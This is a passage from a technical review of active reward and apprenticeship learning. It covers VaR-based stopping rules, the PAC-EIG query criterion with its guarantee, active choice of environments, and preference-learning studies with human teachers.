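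normalised loss = [V(best policy) − V(learned policy)] / [V(best policy) − V(random policy)].

It stops when a 95 per cent confidence bound on the value at risk of this loss falls below a threshold ε. The loss is 0 when the learned policy is optimal and 1 when it is no better than acting at random.

Dividing the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one prevents it from becoming negative, as the earlier normalised loss could. If the best policy is worth −10, the learned policy −20 and a random policy −60, the loss is now 20 per cent instead of −100 per cent. Adding a constant to every reward also no longer changes the result. But the measure can exaggerate trivial losses when a random policy is almost as good as the best one, because the gap is then small.

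The rule also covers risks that ActiveVaR misses, because the values are averages over the starting states. In the example of 20 rooms, each with a 4 per cent chance of losing 100, if the robot is equally likely to start in any room, the 0.95-VaR of the average loss is 10. The robot would keep asking unless the threshold allowed a loss of 10.

Trinh, Chen and Brown tested the rule on gridworlds, simulated driving, Lunar Lander and a task of steering around lava. They measured its accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its policy is good enough and never stops when the loss is too large. In the grid and driving tasks, the score was close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The older guarantees based on feature frequencies would need over a million demonstrations to certify a loss of 0.1 in a gridworld.

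They also compared it with two simpler rules. One stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations. It often stopped early in the grid and driving tasks, but it was much less accurate, because a run of similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. The other holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy agrees with all of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the VaR rule's, but it needed more demonstrations.

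The rule's rate of wrong decisions to stop stayed below 5 per cent until about 20 per cent of the teacher's demonstrations were suboptimal. In a variant for robots that already have a working policy, the robot stops when the new policy is better by a chosen percentage. This variant divides the improvement by the old policy's value, so the problem with negative values returns. If the old policy is worth −20 and the new one −10, the formula gives an improvement of −50 per cent.

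Eleven people then taught the robot through a web page, with ε at 0.3. The VaR rule stopped after they had demonstrated 22 per cent of the states in the gridworld and 25 per cent in the driving task, while the other two rules needed between 45 and 69 per cent. People rated the resulting policies slightly higher under the VaR rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study reports no other measure of quality for human teachers, so how often the rule was right is known only from simulation.

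In the study's simulations, letting the robot ask where its VaR was highest reduced the number of demonstrations by about 13 per cent compared with random states. The human teachers, who chose the states themselves, needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher at the same threshold. Trinh, Chen and Brown suspect that people pick informative examples, but they did not test the robot's questions against the examples people chose. If they are right, random demonstrations are too weak a baseline for judging active methods, because a real teacher may do much better without being asked.

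## 2025 and 2026: asking what tells most about the policy's errors

ActiveVaR scores a question by how much the learned policy could lose, without predicting the answer. ARC does predict what the answer would reveal about the reward, but it doesn't use the learned policy. EMG considers both the policy and the possible answers, but it needs a planning run for every possible answer. PAC-EIG, which Bajgar and colleagues proposed in 2025, also considers both and takes almost no computation beyond sampling from the posterior. The robot uses it to request the demonstration expected to give the most information about where its policy errs.

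### One criterion for each aim

Bajgar and colleagues measure success differently for reward learning and apprenticeship learning. In reward learning, the goal is to minimise the entropy of the posterior over rewards. In apprenticeship learning, the goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is ε or more with probability at most δ. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.1, the robot must be at least 90 per cent sure that its policy's regret is below 1. This implies a 0.9-VaR of at most 1, so the target is close to the stopping rule of Trinh, Chen and Brown.

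For reward learning they propose Reward-EIG, where EIG stands for expected information gain. It is the mutual information between the reward r and the demonstration τ that the person would give from a starting state s₀:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀).

To estimate it, the robot draws rewards from the posterior and, for each one, simulates a demonstration by an expert with that reward. It divides the demonstration's probability under that reward by its average probability under all the sampled rewards, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. The score is the average of these logarithms. This is Houlsby and colleagues' formula applied to whole demonstrations.

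For apprenticeship learning, the direct approach would be for the robot to request the demonstration after which it expects the lowest regret. This extends EMG to whole demonstrations, though the paper does not cite Cohn and colleagues. Bajgar and colleagues reject the approach because it takes too much computation. The robot would have to update its posterior and plan again for every demonstration the person might give. With five actions and five steps, there are 3,125 possible action sequences from each starting state.

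### From total regret to labelled errors

Seeking information about the regret takes less computation than trying to reduce it directly. Bajgar and colleagues show why the total regret is the wrong target. Suppose one action is worth 0 for certain. Of two others, one is worth 50 and the other −100, but the robot does not know which is which. Each of the two is worth −25 on average, so the policy for the mean reward picks the safe action, and its regret is exactly 50. The robot already knows this, so a question would give it no information about the total regret, even though a reliable person's answer would show which action is worth 50.

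PAC-EIG uses the immediate regret in each state, which leaves out later mistakes, and breaks it down by action. Relative to an alternative action a, it is

R(s, a) = max(0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))),

where π is the learned policy and Q* holds the optimal Q-values for the true reward. In the example, the regret relative to each risky action is either 0 or 50, so the robot still has something to learn.

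The robot then gives every combination of state and alternative action one of three labels:

- correct, if the regret is zero;
- approximately correct, if it is positive but below (1 − γ)ε;
- not correct, if it is (1 − γ)ε or more.

Multiplying a limit on the total regret by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, gives a limit for each state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that loses less than 0.1 at every step loses less than 1 in total.

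If E is the full set of labels, the score is

PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀).

In an earlier example, information gain about the reward led the robot to ask about a state where it already knew the best action. PAC-EIG is 0 in that state, because the label is "correct" under every candidate reward. It is 0.046 bits in the state where the robot does not know the best action.

PAC-EIG also avoids the main weakness of EMG. Like IDRL, it can give a positive score to a question even if no single answer would change the policy.

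While choosing questions, the robot uses a policy that takes, in each state, the action most likely to be optimal. The proof of the guarantee relies on this policy, but the policy can take unnecessary risks. In the example with the safe action, it picks one of the two risky actions and has an expected loss of 75 instead of 50. A robot that had to stop asking questions early would do better to use the policy that is optimal for the mean reward.

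### Estimating the score

The robot estimates PAC-EIG from Q-functions sampled from its posterior:

1. Work out the labels for each sampled Q-function.
2. Simulate an expert's demonstration from s₀ for each sample.
3. Compute the probability of that demonstration given the labels, by averaging the expert's action probabilities over all samples with the same labels.
4. Divide by the demonstration's probability averaged over all samples, take the logarithm, and average the results.

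In the experiments, sampling took between five seconds and about five minutes per question, and scoring added a negligible amount.

Step 3 has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. On an 8 by 8 grid with five actions, there are 256 labels, and the robot kept only 250 samples. If just 20 labels were still uncertain and independent of each other, they could form more than a million combinations, and almost every sample would have a different one. The average in step 3 would then cover a single sample, making the estimate identical to that for Reward-EIG. The two criteria can only differ in practice once most labels are settled or many samples have the same labels.

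### Weighting by visits

PAC-EIG treats all states alike, but an error matters more in a state the robot visits often. The policy's regret is the sum over states of

ν(s) R(s),

where ν(s) is the expected number of discounted visits and R(s) is the immediate regret. In the two-state counterexample to ActiveVaR, with a discount factor of 0.9, the robot expects 0.5 visits to the first state and 0.95 to the second. The expected immediate regrets are 2 and 10, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, the expected regret found earlier.

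The weighted version of PAC-EIG multiplies each immediate regret by ν(s) before labelling it. The effect depends on the labels, which Bajgar and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, "correct" means a regret of exactly zero. A small positive weight never turns a positive regret into zero, so the robot still gets credit for learning which action is better in a state it almost never visits. In an appendix, the lowest category covers everything up to half the limit, so errors in rarely visited states no longer count.

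The four-state example from the discussion of risk shows the difference. The table gives the scores in bits, with a limit of 2 on the weighted regret.

| State | Possible regret times chance of starting there | "Correct" means zero | "Correct" means up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.843 | **0.843** |
| C | 5 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| D | 0.5 | **0.935** | 0 |

With the main text's labels, the robot asks in D, as it would under Reward-EIG, and the weights have no effect. With the appendix's labels, it asks in B, as it would under EMG. Either way, it does not ask in C, where it could lose 100, because the labels do not record how far a loss exceeds the limit.

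### The guarantee and its size

Bajgar and colleagues prove that a robot using the unweighted PAC-EIG will reach the PAC condition, and they bound the expected number of questions. The proof has three steps:

1. If the policy does not yet meet the condition, its regret reaches ε with probability above δ. Whenever that happens, the immediate regret is at least (1 − γ)ε in some state. With S states, at least one of them must therefore have such a regret with probability δ/S or more.
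2. In that state, the robot's action may be optimal or clearly worse than some alternative. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks the alternative more often if it is better, so the answer provides at least a certain minimum of information about the labels.
3. The labels have a finite entropy to begin with, and the robot cannot learn more than that. Dividing this entropy by the minimum information per question gives the bound.

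For A actions, the bound is

4 ln 3 · A³ (A − 1)⁴ S² / [δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²].

With 64 states, 4 actions, a beta of 2, a discount factor of 0.9, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.1, the labels have at most 844 nats of entropy. The guaranteed gain is about 0.00000003 nats per question, so the bound is roughly 28 billion questions. For the 10 by 10 grid in the experiments, with five actions, a beta of 4 and an ε of 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion questions, but the weighted version met the condition within 50.

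The bound is too large to be useful for planning a teaching session, and Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that it is tight. It also does not show that choosing questions helps. A robot could ignore all scores, ask about 7,400 times in each of the 64 states, and copy the most frequent answer in each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, its regret would be below 1 with probability at least 0.9. This would take about 470,000 questions, some 60,000 times fewer than the bound for PAC-EIG.

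The result is useful because it guarantees that some question has a positive score as long as the policy falls short of the target, so the robot cannot get stuck. EMG, ActiveVaR and action entropy lack this property, as earlier examples showed. However, the theorem assumes that the robot computes the mutual information exactly and has the right prior and the right beta. "Probably" refers to the robot's own posterior, so an error in the model of the person can make a bad policy look safe.

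### Three grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested their criteria with simulated experts on three kinds of grid, running 16 random instances of each for 150 questions.

The 6 by 6 grid has a goal worth 100, three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a jail cell that the robot can never leave. On this grid, action entropy led the robot to start every demonstration in the jail cell, so it learned nothing useful. With Reward-EIG or PAC-EIG, the robot found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 instances.

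In the 10 by 10 grid, each cell has its own random reward, and the robot always starts in one of two cells. The person answers action queries with a beta of 4. The weighted version of PAC-EIG brought the true regret to zero by the fiftieth question. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR learned the reward about equally well but left more regret. The unweighted PAC-EIG performed much like these two, so Bajgar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the weights. An effect this large fits the appendix's labels better than the main text's, because the robot's moves fail at random 10 per cent of the time, which gives it some chance of reaching nearly every cell.

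The 8 by 8 grid also has a random reward in each cell, but the robot can start anywhere, and beta is 2. Of the earlier criteria, only ActiveVaR roughly matched Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG did about equally well at learning the reward and at reducing regret. Given how the robot estimates the scores, it may have been choosing nearly the same questions with both.

The starting cells help to explain why the two aims diverged in one grid but not in the other. A robot that can start anywhere has to choose well everywhere, so it must know how rewards compare across the whole grid. A question that improves its knowledge of the reward therefore usually improves its policy too. With two starting cells, a robot following its policy crosses only part of the grid. It needs to know just enough about the rest to be sure that no better route leads through it, but Reward-EIG counts information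 about a remote corner as much as information about cells along the route.

The two grids also differ in size and in beta, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting cells. The comparison within the 10 by 10 grid is cleaner, but only the weighted criterion used information about where the robot starts. ActiveVaR scores each state as if the robot began there. The test did not include EMG, which has always taken the starting state into account, or a version of ActiveVaR weighted by visits. The results therefore show that the weights matter, but not that information about errors is the best quantity to weight.

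All three grids are small, the simulated experts behaved exactly as the robot assumed, and the robot knew beta. In the two random grids, the true rewards also came from the robot's prior. Bajgar and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

In an earlier workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues proposed only information gain about the reward, with no guarantee for the policy. They concentrated on reducing the computation by having the robot simulate more demonstrations from starting states that might still have the highest score. Simulating equally many from each state took about twice as many simulations to do as well. On grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 cells, information gain beat both random questions and asking where the Q-values are most uncertain. On the smaller grid, the Q-value rule did better than random questions at first and then worse, because it kept selecting cells where no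 demonstration could reduce the uncertainty.

### Choosing the environment

The workshop paper's formulation also lets the robot choose the transition probabilities, but its experiments varied only the starting state. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the robot choose among environments that share a reward but differ in their transitions, with the aim of inferring a reward that leads to good policies in all of them. In a robotics lab, for instance, changing an object's friction or mass can cost far less than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration.

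For each environment P, the robot computes a matrix H_P that describes how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward. Changes that would not affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, count for nothing. Adding up the matrices of the environments used so far gives the accumulated information H. The version used in the experiments scores an environment by

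log det(I + H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)).

With a single unknown parameter, the score is log(1 + new information / old information). An environment that offers one unit of information scores 0.69 if the robot already has one unit, and 0.10 if it has ten.

The matrix H_P also determines how much loss an error in the reward causes the policy in environment P. The loss is zero if the error would not change behaviour there and large if it would change behaviour a lot. Villin and colleagues use this to bound the policy's loss by the remaining information, so in their setting a criterion about the reward also gives a guarantee for the policy.

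After a warm-up phase in which the robot tries each environment in turn, the bound on the largest loss is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted loss therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with about four times as many in the bound for PAC-EIG when ε is small. But the two losses are defined differently, because Villin and colleagues reward randomness in behaviour and let the robot itself act partly at random.

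This guarantee is also far from practice, because with the experiments' 100-step demonstrations, the warm-up that the theorem requires would take more than ten million rounds. Villin and colleagues used a third of their 100 demonstrations for the warm-up, or skipped it. They then measured the largest loss in 1,000 environments the robot had not seen. The table gives averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set with 10 environments each.

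| Choice of environment | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| By information, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| By information, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier design method (Buening and colleagues, 2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments were about equally different from each other, taking them in turn was nearly as good as choosing among them. In the uneven set, where some environments were much more informative than others, choosing reduced the loss by about a third. Lopes and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with action queries in 2009.

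In a second test with 100 random mazes, the robot needed 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes to do as well as it did with 100 when it took them in turn. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary cells all have the same reward.

Villin and colleagues also analyse an expert whose actions are more random or less random than the robot assumes, which means the robot's beta is wrong. The robot then infers a reward that is too large or too small by a constant factor. This does not change which action is best, but it does change the behaviour of a robot that acts partly at random. The bound gains an extra term equal to the expert's own loss. This term grows with the square of the relative error, and more demonstrations do not remove it. The theorem only covers small errors. With the settings used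 in the experiments, the assumed beta would have to be within about 0.001% of the true value.

### Continuous control and human teachers

Using these criteria in continuous states requires a posterior that is fast to compute and represents uncertainty accurately. Bajgar and colleagues tried an existing variational inference method, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the method's use of a single Q-function estimate, which leaves no uncertainty about the policy.

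The new method fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the Q-values and derives the rewards from it, which avoids planning for each candidate reward. The paper's tests cover gridworlds, Lunar Lander, a simulated highway and two Atari games, with both fixed demonstrations and active learning.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) applies information gain to a different kind of question, comparisons, to tune the controller of a simulated one-wheeled robot so that it follows a given path. The method constructs each comparison from the whole continuous range of settings instead of picking it from a random sample of candidates. It had the lowest tracking error in all the experiments, though picking from a sample sometimes came close. Random comparisons did worst. Tracking error measures the resulting behaviour directly, not just the accuracy of the reward.

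Two other papers from 2026 ask real people to compare trajectories instead of giving demonstrations. *CRED* (2026) varies the environment as well as the trajectories it shows. In its user study, participants taught a robot a tabletop task and a navigation task. The researchers told participants what to want, so they could compare the learned reward with a known one. On the tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 with two alternative methods. A high correlation does not guarantee a low policy loss, for the same reasons that Reward-EIG differs from PAC-EIG.

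In the *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) study, each participant answered ten comparisons in each of two versions of a coffee task. The robot's initial information left the role of a laptop unclear in one version and the role of a person in the other. The robot updated its posterior after every answer, so its questions adapted to each participant. The study varied the robot's prior and whether participants received an explanation to guide their answers. The researchers expected explanations to improve the learned reward and make the questions easier to answer. None of the criteria tested on simulated experts takes this possible effect into account.
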